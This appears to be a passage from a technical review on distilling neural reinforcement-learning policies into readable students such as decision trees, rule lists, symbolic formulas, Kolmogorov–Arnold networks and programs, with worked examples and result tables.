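OCAtari's memory method works because it can read an Atari game's memory. Most robots and vehicles instead need a detector that finds objects in camera images, and it will make mistakes. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) measured the effects of such mistakes in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*. They built SCoBots with a detector that learns from game frames without labels, and distilled the networks into sets of if-then rules. They tried this with the full set of relations and with a pruned set from which people had removed the relations they considered unnecessary.

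| Game and relations | Network, true objects | Network, detected objects | Rules, true objects | Rules, detected objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, full set | 17.4 | 16.8 | 4.8 | −7.6 |
| Pong, pruned | 19.0 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| Boxing, full set | 93.0 | 65.0 | 91.2 | 51.8 |
| Boxing, pruned | 78.8 | 39.8 | 67.2 | 37.8 |

These are average scores over five episodes for agents whose networks had two hidden layers. In Boxing, detection errors lowered the rules' score by nearly 40 points with the full set of relations, far more than distillation did. In Pong, the pruned rules lost almost nothing. Skiing, a third game, served only to test the detector, which often labeled trees as the player.

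Even a fairly accurate concept predictor can give the same output for states the student needs to tell apart. If two states differ in one concept and the predictor is right with probability δ, independently in each state, its outputs for the two states differ with probability δ² + (1 − δ)². At 90% accuracy this is 82%, which includes cases where both outputs are wrong. When the student then picks the wrong action, its rule may describe the teacher well but have received a false input. Where true concept values are available, it is therefore worth measuring the student's agreement with the teacher using those as well as the predicted values.

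The effect of pruning is harder to interpret. It made the Pong rules much better, but with true objects the Boxing network's score fell from 93.0 to 78.8. The people who pruned the relations probably removed something useful in Boxing.

### An engineered feature for a falling pole

Some students read a quantity that an engineer designed for the task. In the master's seminar project *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) used one for an inverted pendulum, a pole that an agent must balance on a moving cart. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω. The teacher is a neural network that can apply any force between −3 and 3.

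Whether the pole needs a push depends on θ and ω together. A pole that leans right but is swinging back quickly may need no push to correct the lean. On a graph of θ against ω, the boundary between pushing left and pushing right is therefore a diagonal line. An axis-aligned tree compares one input at a time with a threshold, so it can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase of small steps. Al-Tamari and Kadour added a feature they call pole urgency:

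$$P = \theta + K_d\,\omega$$

K_d is a constant that weights the angular velocity. If K_d were 0.5, a pole leaning right by 0.05 radians and swinging back at 0.2 radians per second would have an urgency P of −0.05, so the tree could treat it as a pole falling left. The tree needs only one test on P to represent the whole diagonal boundary.

Al-Tamari and Kadour added random noise to the teacher's actions while recording them, so that the data included recoveries from near-falls, and then fitted a tree with a maximum depth of 7. The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, as the teacher did. Its control was much rougher than the teacher's, because each leaf holds a single force and the tree kept switching between pushes in opposite directions. They warn that this could wear out real hardware. They also report that the pole swung about 0.5 radians to each side,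 which can't be right if an episode ends when the pole reaches 0.2095 radians.

They credit the feature with keeping the tree shallow, which is plausible given the geometry. But they don't report results for a tree trained without it, so its contribution is unknown. A tree of the same depth that used only the four original numbers might also have balanced the pole.

The urgency feature needs no further justification if the tree is meant to replace the network, but it weakens the tree as an explanation of the network. Urgency is the formula of a classical proportional-derivative controller, which engineers have long used for such tasks. Al-Tamari and Kadour supplied it as an input, so finding it in the tree is not evidence that the network computes anything similar. Offering the tree several rival features, such as urgency with different values of K_d, would at least show whether this one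 fits the data better than the others.

### A test for omitted information

Pole urgency adds no information, because it is a function of θ and ω. But a student without the Ms. Pac-Man maze as an input may lack information its teacher used. One can test for such omissions by refitting the student with more inputs and measuring how much action agreement rises.

For example, suppose the teacher on the ring of four positions stays at 1 and 3 and moves right from 2 and 4. A student that reads only whether the position number is divisible by 3 can match the teacher in at most three of the four positions. Adding whether the number is even raises agreement from 75% to 100%, so the first student lacked an input it needed. Removing divisibility by 3 then leaves agreement at 100%, so the student doesn't need that input.

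In a larger task, a small tree might also improve because the new inputs suit the kind of splits it makes, as urgency suits an axis-aligned tree. The test should therefore include a model flexible enough to use any inputs it is given.

1. Collect states with the teacher's actions, the student's inputs and the extra inputs the teacher had. Set some whole episodes aside.
2. Fit a flexible model, such as a large random forest or a neural network, to the student's inputs alone, and measure its agreement on the episodes set aside.
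3. Add the extra inputs, refit the model and measure again. The rise estimates how much the student's inputs leave out.
4. Compare the student itself with the model from step 2. This gap comes mostly from the student's simpler form.

Suppose a small tree that reads object positions agrees with its teacher in 85% of states, a forest with the same inputs in 88%, and a forest that also reads the maze in 97%. A bigger tree with the same inputs could then gain about 3 points, and adding the maze could gain another 9. If the teacher picks some of its actions at random, even a student with every input will stay below 100% agreement.

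A small rise in agreement doesn't prove that omitting the input is harmless. The input may matter only in a few states, and mistakes in those states may be serious, so it helps to check where agreement changed as well as by how much.

The test can also miss an input that has a close substitute. In Pong the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found agents that relied on the paddle instead of the ball. A student that reads only the ball could copy such an agent well, so adding the paddle would barely raise agreement. The test can detect the omission only if its data include states where the paddle doesn't follow the ball.

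## Decision trees and rule lists as students

About half of the students Saulières counted are decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests to the inputs. Each result leads either to another test or to a leaf, which gives the action.

### Growing a tree from the teacher's actions

The training data are a list of states, each paired with the action the teacher chose there. CART, the standard algorithm since 1984, starts with all the states in one group. It tries every input and every threshold and keeps the test that makes the actions within each of the two resulting groups as uniform as possible. It splits each new group the same way until the group contains only one action or the tree reaches a size limit. Each leaf gives the most common action among its states.

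The usual measure of uniformity is the Gini impurity, which Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, write as

$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

where p_k is the share of the group's states in which the teacher chose action k. Suppose a group has ten states, six labelled "right" and four labelled "left". Its impurity is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. A test that puts the four lefts and one right on one side, and the other five rights on the other, leaves impurities of 0.32 and 0. The average is 0.16, so this is a good test.

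If the action is a number, such as a force, CART minimises squared error instead, and each leaf outputs the average action of its states. In both cases CART is greedy and never revises a test, so it can miss a smaller tree whose first test scores worse.

### Diagonal boundaries

On a graph of two inputs, each test in an ordinary, axis-aligned tree is a horizontal or vertical line, so the tree can only approximate a sloping boundary, like the falling pole's, with a staircase of these lines. The mountain-car formula also has a sloping boundary, because the choice between "left" and "right" depends on position and velocity together.

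Suppose x and v are both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the teacher pushes right whenever v is greater than x. An oblique tree, whose tests compare a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, needs a single test: is v − x above 0? An axis-aligned tree with a two-step staircase asks whether x is below 0.5, then compares v with 0.25 if it is and with 0.75 if it isn't. That takes three tests and gives the wrong action in an eighth of the square. A staircase with k equal steps needs 2k − 1 tests and is wrong in

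$$\frac{1}{4k}$$

of the square. Getting down to 1% takes 25 steps and 49 tests. A person can still trace any one decision in about six easy comparisons, but has to take in all 49 tests to see that they approximate a straight line.

More inputs make this worse. Garrido-Merchán proves that if each of d inputs has thresholds at B evenly spaced levels, the number of grid cells a tilted boundary crosses grows as B^(d−1). With ten levels and four inputs, the boundary crosses on the order of a thousand cells. A tree may need far fewer leaves, because one leaf can cover many cells when the boundary doesn't depend on some of the inputs.

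Oblique tests are one of several ways to change the basic tree. Soft trees replace yes-or-no answers with probabilities, and trees with linear leaves replace each leaf's fixed action with a formula.

| Tree | What it fits cheaply | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned | Boxes with sides parallel to the axes | Compares one input with a threshold at each test |
| Oblique | Straight boundaries at any angle | Multiplies inputs by weights, adds them up and compares the sum with a threshold |
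| Soft | Gradual changes from one action to another | Works out a weighted sum and a probability at every test, then averages the leaves |
| Linear leaves | Actions that vary steadily within a region | Follows the tests, then works out a weighted sum for each action |

### INTERPRETER and editable trees

A simple way to get some oblique tests is to give CART extra inputs. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called INTERPRETER. It adds the difference between every pair of features, so one threshold can test whether the ball is above the paddle, and the reader only has to subtract to follow the test. But the weights are always 1 and −1, which suits screen coordinates better than quantities with different units. The mountain-car boundary has weights of about 1.7 and −39, so INTERPRETER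 would still need a staircase of splits to approximate it.

The number of pairwise differences grows quickly with the number of features. The game Seaquest has 172 features, which make 14,706 pairs. INTERPRETER therefore drops features that never change during play, which leaves 54 features and 1,431 pairs. Without this step, it ran out of memory on the largest games.

Trees with 64 nodes matched or beat their networks on six of eight Atari games. Trees without the differences performed far worse than the networks on these games, even with many nodes. INTERPRETER failed on two simulated walking robots, Walker2d and Hopper, and on the game Tennis.

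INTERPRETER writes each tree as Python if-else statements, which people can edit. In Seaquest, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives no points for picking them up, so the agent seldom brought any to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line that sends the submarine up once it has a diver, which raised the share of runs with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%. In Pong, only one test in the program used the opponent's paddle. They changed that test to use the ball instead, and the program then kept working when the opponent stood still. These edits fix the program but not the network, so they help if the program replaces the network.

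They also distilled a policy whose reasons they already knew, a human expert's schedule for fertilising maize. The expert applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The tree matched the expert's actions 100% of the time, and an agronomist judged that its inputs made sense for growing maize. But its tests subtract days, grain weight or biomass from a nitrogen reading. The tree is a poor explanation of how this expert decides, because nobody could recover the three dates from those tests.

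### Jerky control and linear leaves

Leaves with fixed actions can only approximate a teacher whose actions vary smoothly. Suppose a teacher can apply any force from −3 to 3 and the tree has eight evenly spaced force levels. The tree's force can then be off by up to 0.375, and it jumps by 0.75 whenever the tree switches from one level to the next. Such jumps are why Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree kept switching between opposite pushes. More leaves make the jumps smaller but the tree longer.

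A leaf with a linear formula can vary its output smoothly within its region, but the output may still jump where two regions meet. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) combines linear leaves with oblique tests. It handles continuous actions and turns the finished tree into a short set of rules.

1. **Collect and even out the states.** The teacher acts in the environment, and ORCAID groups the visited states into clusters. It then picks cluster centres at random, adds noise to the continuous inputs and asks the teacher for its action in each new state. Without this step, the student would mostly fit the few regions where the teacher spends its time.

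2. **Prepare the search for a split.** Principal component analysis compresses the inputs into a smaller number of combinations, which ORCAID rescales to run from 0 to 1.

3. **Try random boundaries.** With m combinations, m points are enough to fix a flat boundary, just as two points fix a line. ORCAID picks m states at random, finds the boundary through them and repeats this many times. For example, the points (0.25, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25) give the line where the two coordinates add up to 0.75.

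4. **Refine the best one.** If the best random boundary still leaves too much error, an evolutionary search adjusts its weights. ORCAID then converts the boundary back to the original inputs.

5. **Simplify the leaves.** Each leaf gets one linear formula per action. ORCAID removes an input from a formula if its weight is tiny or if the error barely rises without it.

6. **Merge leaves into rules.** If one formula fits two neighbouring leaves nearly as well as two formulas did, ORCAID merges them. It then simplifies the conditions that say when each formula applies.

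The searches in steps 3 and 4 score a boundary by how well separate linear formulas fit the states on each side:

$$\ell = \frac{|L|}{N}\,\text{MSE}_L + \frac{|R|}{N}\,\text{MSE}_R$$

Here |L| and |R| are the numbers of states on the two sides, N is their total, and MSE is the mean squared error of the fitted actions. The procedure then repeats with states that the student reaches when acting on its own.

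The noise in step 1 may also help because it changes each input separately, which weakens the correlations that let a student rely on the wrong input. However, some of the resulting states may be impossible.

ORCAID produced two rules for a version of the mountain car with continuous force. One sets the force to 0.8x + 0.4 and the other to 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9. With x and v scaled from 0 to 1, the first formula is always positive and the second always negative, so the rules amount to "push right" and "push left" with varying strength. A reader still has to check three conditions to know which rule applies.

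### ORCAID's results on nine tasks

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with ordinary trees and with Cubist, an older method whose rules have single-input conditions and linear formulas. The table gives each student's return as a percentage of its teacher's. The student's size, in brackets, is roughly the total count of numbers and conditions in the model.

| Task | ORCAID | Ordinary tree | Cubist |
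|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% (24) | 99% (185) | 97% (49) |
| Pendulum | 92% (59) | 93% (1,625) | 95% (250) |
| Lunar Lander | 90% (316) | 39% (4,099) | 88% (1,161) |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84% (19) | 85% (848) | 82% (27) |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103% (146) | 5% (4,147) | 69% (1,595) |
| Reacher | 80% (457) | 56% (3,328) | 81% (4,820) |
| Swimmer | 90% (62) | 95% (2,384) | 101% (2,761) |
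| Hopper | 89% (720) | 17% (4,238) | 86% (850) |
| Half Cheetah | 78% (3,215) | 47% (6,032) | 85% (7,500) |

The ordinary tree kept up on four tasks and fell far behind on the other five. Its worst result was on the double pendulum, where small errors in the force quickly topple the poles. Linear leaves explain part of ORCAID's advantage. When the researchers replaced ORCAID's linear leaves with fixed actions on Pendulum, the return of a depth-3 model dropped from 92% to 78%. Merging had a smaller effect on that model's return, raising it from 90% to 92%, and reduced its size from 69 to 59.

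The sizes exaggerate the gap between ORCAID and ordinary trees. Judging from the figures, a tree's size is its number of leaves times the sum of its depth and the number of inputs. By that count, a tree with one test and two leaves has a size of 10 on the inverted pendulum. The tree of size 848 probably has a little over 70 leaves, so about 140 thresholds and outputs, which is still far more than ORCAID's 19. On Half Cheetah, every student in the table is too large to read in full.

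ORCAID looks better as a replacement for the teacher than as a surrogate. Cubist's actions were closer than ORCAID's to the teacher's on seven of the nine tasks, and on the inverted pendulum even the ordinary tree copied the teacher more closely than ORCAID did. The evidence on readability is also indirect, because the judges were six language models rather than people. They preferred ORCAID's rules to the trees on seven tasks and split evenly on the other two.

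### Using mirrored rules to improve the teacher

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used the rules to look for weaknesses in the teacher. Many control tasks are symmetric, so a teacher that handles a situation well should also handle its mirror image well. They took a rule from the student and reversed the sign of one or more inputs in its condition. They then used the rule's action wherever the mirrored condition held and the teacher's action everywhere else. If the return rose, the teacher had been acting poorly in those states.

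For example, in Swimmer, a simulated chain of links that moves by bending two joints, one rule's condition is a weighted sum of five inputs, with the largest weight, 0.7, on the angle of the second joint. The mirrored rule changes this weight to −0.7 and keeps the formulas for the joints' torques.

The researchers tested 25 random choices of mirrored rules at a time, with 500 episodes for each, and corrected for the number of comparisons. On Lunar Lander, ORCAID's rules significantly improved the teacher in six to nine of nine runs, depending on the number of mirrored rules and inputs, by up to 8.2%. On the inverted pendulum, the rules helped in two or three of nine runs, by up to 18%. A model with a single test was often enough.

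Ordinary trees can be used in the same way. On Lunar Lander they improved the results in all nine runs, but by at most 4.9%, and the researchers had to try many more tree sizes to achieve this.

A higher return shows that the teacher can do better in those states, but a missed symmetry may not be the reason. If every input changes sign, the mirrored force is the same force in the opposite direction. ORCAID's unchanged formula gives that force only if it has no constant term, and both torque formulas in the Swimmer rule have one. Some gains may instead come from a linear formula working better than the network in that region.

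### Soft trees

A soft tree sends each state down both branches of every test. The probability of taking the right-hand branch is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

where x is the list of inputs, w their weights and b a constant. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the output is the average over all leaves, weighted by the chance of reaching each one. Because the output changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can train the whole tree at once instead of choosing one test at a time.

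Soft trees are harder to read because every leaf contributes to the output. If a state takes the more likely branch with probability 0.7 at each of three tests, it reaches the most likely leaf with a probability of only 0.34. The other seven leaves supply about two thirds of the output, so a person who follows only the most likely path misses most of what determines it. If each test were 99% certain, that path would account for 97% of the output. Forcing every test to take its more likely branch leaves a single path to read, but the student may then choose different actions.

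Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) distilled a network that played a Super Mario game into a soft tree. Each test in the tree has a weight for every input, so they could treat the weights as a filter and see which parts of the observation led towards which actions. They described this as a preliminary step. In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021) point out that these filters highlight which inputs are important, but a person may also want to know the values at which the action changes.

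### Rules for states with several good actions

The 2021 paper therefore uses if-then rules. Every path through an ordinary tree is already a rule, but all the paths share the first test. A rule learner builds each rule separately. The one that Coppens and Steckelmacher's team adapted, CN2, looks for a rule that covers many states and is usually right about them. It scores each candidate by

$$\text{WRA} = \frac{n_r}{n}\left(\frac{p_r}{n_r}-\frac{p}{n}\right)$$

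where n is the number of states and p the number in which the teacher chose the rule's action. The rule covers n_r states and is right in p_r of them. Suppose the teacher jumps in 300 of 1,000 states, and a rule for jumping covers 200 states and is right in 150. Its score is 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.3) = 0.09.

Ordinary CN2 treats one action as correct in each state, so it can produce unnecessary rules for distinctions that don't matter. If Mario's network gives "run" a probability of 0.48 and "run and jump" 0.47, their order may flip from one state to the next for no important reason. Coppens and colleagues count either action as correct, so one rule can cover all of these states. They then adjust the rules based on their performance in the game. In the Mario game, a few rules were enough to capture the learned policy.

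This shortcut relies on the teacher giving similar probabilities to actions of similar quality. Their training algorithm produces teachers that do this, but other algorithms may not. Adjusting the rules for performance also makes more sense when the student is meant to replace the teacher than when it is meant to explain the teacher.

### Prolog decision lists

Each of Garrido-Merchán's students is an ordered list of rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. The student follows the first rule whose condition holds. The method builds the list by repeatedly adding the rule with the best combination of coverage and accuracy on the remaining states.

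One list plays DoorKey, a grid puzzle in which the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In plain English, it is:

1. If there is a path to the goal, move along it.
2. If facing the key, pick it up.
3. If facing the door and carrying the key, operate the door.
4. If facing the door, operate the door.
5. If there is a path to the key, move along it.
6. If there is a path to the door, move along it.
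7. If the way ahead is blocked, turn right.
8. Otherwise, operate whatever is ahead.

The list is easy to read, but a reader has to consider each rule together with the ones around it. Deleting rule 3 would change nothing, because rule 4 gives the same action without the key. Read alone, though, rule 3 suggests that the policy checks for the key before it tries the door.

To move along a path, the program also has to search for the shortest route, which it does in separate code. Garrido-Merchán wrote that code, so, as with pole urgency, its presence in the student is not evidence that the network also searches for the shortest route.

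The choice of inputs mattered much more than the choice between a tree and a list. The lists came from networks trained on an 8×8 grid and worked just as well on other sizes, with an average return of 0.947 on a 6×6 grid and 0.988 on a 16×16 grid. Decision trees that used the same route-finding inputs did about as well. Trees that used absolute coordinates scored zero on both new sizes and typically had more than 350 leaves, compared with about 17 for the trees that used route-finding inputs.

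When the inputs are only physical measurements, lists can do worse than trees. On CartPole, another pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 500, the lists scored an average of 78.5 points less than ordinary trees and did worse with all 15 teachers. Garrido-Merchán attributes this to a tree reusing its early tests across many leaves, which a list cannot do. The lists beat a set of voting rules modelled on the Mario work by 59 points.

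### Pruning large trees

CART keeps adding tests as long as they improve the fit, so a distilled tree can easily grow too large to read. Ringer and Tokic started with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and compared three ways of cutting them down, including limiting the depth and turning a node into a leaf once its Gini impurity is low enough. After each cut, they merged neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing what it does.

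The third method prunes the tree based on its performance. It runs the policy, counts how often each node is visited and removes a batch of the least visited ones. If the return falls too far, it puts the batch back and tries removing each half separately. This keeps nodes that are rarely used but essential, such as those that help the agent recover from a near-fall. This method gave the best results on most tasks.

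On a version of Lunar Lander with continuous actions, pruning cut the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and its return fell from 90% of the teacher's to 78%. The decline was uneven, with a return of only 52% at 116 leaves. Returns varied widely between episodes, so the best score among many pruned trees will partly reflect luck. The tree Ringer and Tokic chose should be tested on new episodes before anyone relies on its score.

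Pruning can't rescue a tree that was never good enough. On Walker2d, the 1,024-leaf tree earned 1,815 points and its teacher 3,917.

Anyone pruning a surrogate tree should check after each cut that the tree still chooses the same actions as the network, including in rare states, rather than checking its return. If a branch makes the same mistake as the network, removing it could raise the return and hide the mistake from the reader.

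### Trees that change when the data change

A small change in the training data can produce a very different tree. Suppose test A sorts 90 of 100 states correctly and test B sorts 89. CART will probably put A at the top. If two states that both tests sorted correctly are replaced with two that only B sorts correctly, B leads by 89 to 88, and CART will probably put B at the top instead. It then grows the branches below from different groups of states, so the rest of the tree can change too.

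Near-ties between candidate splits are common when inputs are correlated. In Pong, Kohler and colleagues report a 99.9% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. Two trees trained on slightly different games might agree on almost every action, yet one could suggest that the agent follows the ball and the other that it follows the opponent's paddle.

Coppens and Steckelmacher's team preferred rules to trees partly because they considered rules more robust. But CN2 also chooses one rule at a time, and each choice affects which states remain for the next, so its rules can lack robustness too.

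One can check whether a tree is stable by training trees on several random samples of whole episodes and comparing them. If the tests at the top keep switching between two inputs, the data are not enough to determine which one the teacher uses. To find out, one can change one input while holding the other fixed and see whether the teacher's action changes.

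## Formulas, programs and readable neural networks as students

A tree approximates a sloping boundary with a staircase of tests, whereas a formula can describe it in one line. Programs and some specially built neural networks can also serve as students. All three can copy some teachers more compactly than a tree can, but each leaves part of the policy hard to read.

### Linear policies

A linear student computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action. If it has to output probabilities, the softmax function converts the sums:

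$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{w_a \cdot s + b_a}}{\sum_k e^{w_k \cdot s + b_k}}$$

Here w_a is the list of weights for action a, and b_a is a constant. The mountain-car policy that Kohler and colleagues printed computes the same kind of sum for each action and takes the action with the highest sum.

The weights are easy to misread one at a time. In the mountain-car policy, velocity has a weight of +8.237 in the score for "right", which suggests that a car moving faster to the right is more likely to push right. But only the differences between scores matter. Subtracting the "coast" formula from all three formulas leaves every decision unchanged and gives:

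- left = 1.174x − 53.422v + 1.205
- coast = 0
- right = −0.558x − 14.355v + 0.684

The weight on velocity for "right" is now negative. Higher velocity favours "right" over "left" but also favours "coast" over "right", so a reader has to compare two actions at a time.

Linear students also get long when there are many actions. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) divides the continuous force in a version of the mountain car into 50 separate actions. The linear student performed about as well as its teacher, but it has two weights and a constant for each action, or 150 numbers in total.

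Dispoto and colleagues got a much shorter explanation from an agent that trades a financial asset. The agent sees the order book, which lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell, and its teacher policy is a set of boosted trees. The two inputs that stood out in the linear student were the amounts traders were offering to buy and to sell at the best current prices. The resulting rule is to buy if the first amount is larger and sell short if the second is. This makes sense because strong demand tends to push the price up, but the rule is profitable only when trading is free, as in their simulation.

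Dispoto and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned this rule, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. They compare the student's profit with the teacher's but don't report how often the two chose the same trade. The teacher's own importance scores were also spread over most of the inputs. One could test the rule as an explanation by changing only the two amounts in the rule and seeing whether the teacher switches between buying and selling.

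### Searching for a short formula

Symbolic regression searches for a formula without fixing its shape in advance. The program starts with random expressions built from inputs, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. It repeatedly alters and recombines them, keeping those that have low error for their length. It returns the best formula found at each length, and someone has to choose among them.

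*Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations* (2026) used this method on agents that choose settings for an algebra algorithm, and describes a common way to choose. It considers only formulas whose loss is at most 1.5 times the lowest loss on the list, and picks the one with the highest score. The usual score is the drop in the logarithm of the loss for each added unit of complexity. Here is an invented example:

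| Complexity | Loss | Loss low enough? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | No | |
| 5 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.08 | Yes | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.07 | Yes | 0.01 |

The limit is 0.105, so the rule picks the formula with complexity 5. Its loss is 43% higher than that of the longest formula, and a reader who sees only the chosen formula won't know this.

*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (Landajuela et al., 2021) was an early use of formulas as policies. A recurrent neural network generates candidate formulas, and its training favours the best candidates over the average ones. For robots with several motors, the method starts with a trained network that controls all of them, then substitutes a formula for the network's output one motor at a time. Across eight tasks, the formulas ranked better on average than seven deep reinforcement learning algorithms. But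 the search rewards performance rather than agreement with the trained network, so the formulas replace that network and don't necessarily explain it.

*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on controlling mobile phone networks, also handles one part of the action at a time, but fits each formula to the teacher's own output. The separate formulas can produce impossible combinations, so another module corrects the combined action. A reader has to understand this module as well as the formulas.

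Formulas have worked poorly for walking robots. Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, distilled networks that control a four-legged robot in four gaits. They compared symbolic regression with boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, and with additive curves, which add up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. They measured the fit with R²:

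$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (a-\hat a)^2}{\sum (a-\bar a)^2}$$

where a is the teacher's action, â the student's and ā the teacher's average. A perfect copy has an R² of 1, and a student that always outputs the average has an R² of 0.

| Gait | Symbolic formulas | Boosted trees | Additive curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Trot | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Pace | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
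| Bound | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

An R² of 0.68 means that the typical error is still more than half as large as the normal variation in the teacher's actions. On their own, the formulas kept the robot going for at most a couple of gait cycles. The other two kinds of student kept it going for whole episodes, and the boosted trees earned over 10% more reward than the teacher when walking. The formulas did well only when the teacher supplied some of the actions. When it supplied every second action, they generally matched the other two kinds of student, and when pacing they did 12% better.

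They were not easy to read either, with up to 90 terms. A longer search might have found better ones, as Acero and Li point out, but the searches were already slow.

One way to keep a formula short is to start from one that people already know. The agent in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) protects a trader against changes in the value of an option by holding some of the underlying asset. The Black–Scholes formula, which is standard in finance, gives a holding Δ_BS between 0 and 1. The student adds a correction g to it:

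$$\hat\Delta = \text{clip}\big(\Delta_{BS} + g(m,\tau,\sigma),\,0,\,1\big)$$

The inputs to g are the asset's forward price relative to the option's exercise price (m), the time left (τ) and the expected volatility (σ). If Black–Scholes gives 0.60 and g is −0.05, the student holds 0.55. The search only has to find g, and a trader can see where the student departs from standard practice. The formulas often kept the agent's advantage over Black–Scholes, and sometimes increased it, but they were not always better than the network. As with pole urgency, finding Black–Scholes in the student is not evidence that the network computes it.

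### Curves for one input at a time

Acero and Li's additive curves offer a compromise between a formula and a network. The student's action is

$$\hat a = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

where β₀ is a constant. Each f_i is a curve that a person can plot, and each f_ij is a coloured map for one pair of inputs. For any single action, one can also list how much every term contributed.

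One map shows how a hip joint depends on the thigh of the diagonally opposite leg when the robot trots. The term is near zero except in two corners of the map. It raises the hip's target angle when the thigh's last target was positive but the thigh's position is negative, and lowers it in the reverse case. Perhaps the term responds to a thigh lagging behind its target, though Acero and Li don't test this.

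Their results also show how much the student's architecture can affect the explanation. The boosted trees and the additive curves both fitted the teachers closely, with R² values of at least 0.95, yet they ranked different inputs as the most important. An engineer would draw different conclusions about the same teacher from the two students. Architecture may not be the only cause, because each student also generated some of its own training data. But many of the inputs are closely related, such as joint positions and the previous targets for the same joints, and a student can often use one in place of another.

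Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, stack several layers of such curves. An ordinary network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies the same fixed function at every unit. A KAN puts a separate learned curve on each connection, and its units only add:

$$h_j = \sum_i \phi_{ij}(x_i)$$

Here h_j is the output of unit j and φ_ij is the curve on the connection from input i. After training, one can plot each curve and try to replace it with a familiar function, such as a sine or a parabola. A single-layer KAN is the additive model above without its pair terms.

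A single layer cannot represent some simple rules. Suppose an agent should push right when x and v have the same sign and left when they don't. No sum of a curve in x and a curve in v can do this, because the effect of x depends on v. A KAN with two layers can, by computing the product of the two inputs:

$$xv = \frac{(x+v)^2 - (x-v)^2}{4}$$

The KAN's first layer contains four straight lines, which form x + v and x − v, and its second layer contains two parabolas. All six plots are simple, but the reader needs some algebra to see that together they multiply x by v. The number of plots also grows quickly. A KAN with eight inputs, five middle units and four actions has 60 curves, and the middle units usually have no obvious meaning.

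### Programs in a restricted language

A program can combine formulas with conditions, loops and values stored from earlier steps. A decision tree written out as conditions is a simple example. There are far too many possible programs to try them all, so researchers usually restrict the programming language and use the teacher to guide the search.

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) did both in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, with a method that works as follows:

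1. A person writes a sketch, which fixes the general shape of the program and leaves gaps for conditions and constants.
2. The teacher acts, and the method records what it observed and did.
3. The search makes small changes to the current program, tunes the constants and keeps the version whose actions are closest to the teacher's.
4. The new program acts, the teacher labels the situations it reaches, and the search continues with the larger set of examples.

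They applied this to a car-racing simulator. The programs switch between PID controllers, a standard tool in engineering that works from the error e, the gap between a target and a measurement:

$$u_t = K_p e_t + K_i \sum_{k \le t} e_k + K_d (e_t - e_{t-1})$$

The first term responds to the current error, the second to errors that persist, and the third to how fast the error is changing. A program might set one target engine speed near the middle of the track and a lower one elsewhere. According to Verma and colleagues, such programs can drive more smoothly than the networks and transfer more easily to new tracks.

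An engineer can read a program like this quickly because PID controllers are familiar. But people chose these controllers, so the network may not use anything similar. A restricted language can also leave out something the policy needs. *DiPRL* (2026) warns that its language has no loops or operators for time, so on long tasks the method may produce a readable but not very good program.

Programs can contain formulas that are hard to read as well. In *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), a program chooses between simple rules for deciding which factory job to do next. One branch selects the rule "most work remaining" when

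$$1.00 + 0.79\,LD - 0.84\,AM + 1.20\,AO - 0.84\,JD - 1.84\,ST > 0$$

The paper explains the condition as a preference for this rule when many operations are available (high AO) and their durations are similar (low ST). That explanation is correct but incomplete, because three other inputs can reverse the decision. If every input were 0.5, the sum would be about 0.24. Raising JD and AM to 0.7, with AO and ST unchanged, would lower it to about −0.10. The paper leaves tests with human readers to future work.

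Most of this work scores a program by how often its actions match the teacher's. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) adds a useful check by running a set of symbolic policies on random inputs and counting how many of each policy's actions the distilled program matches. This score still counts only matching actions, but because the original program is known, the test could also check whether the distilled program uses the same inputs.

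### Programs written by language models

In 2025 and 2026, several groups dropped the restricted language and had language models write policies in Python. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a list of the objects on the screen and the available actions. The model writes a program, receives a record of how the program played and scored, and revises it.

One of their programs for Pong moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and stopped within 8 pixels of it. It scored −8, and the record showed that the paddle kept arriving late. The model changed the target to the height the ball would reach five steps later:

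$$y_{\text{target}} = y + 5\,v_y$$

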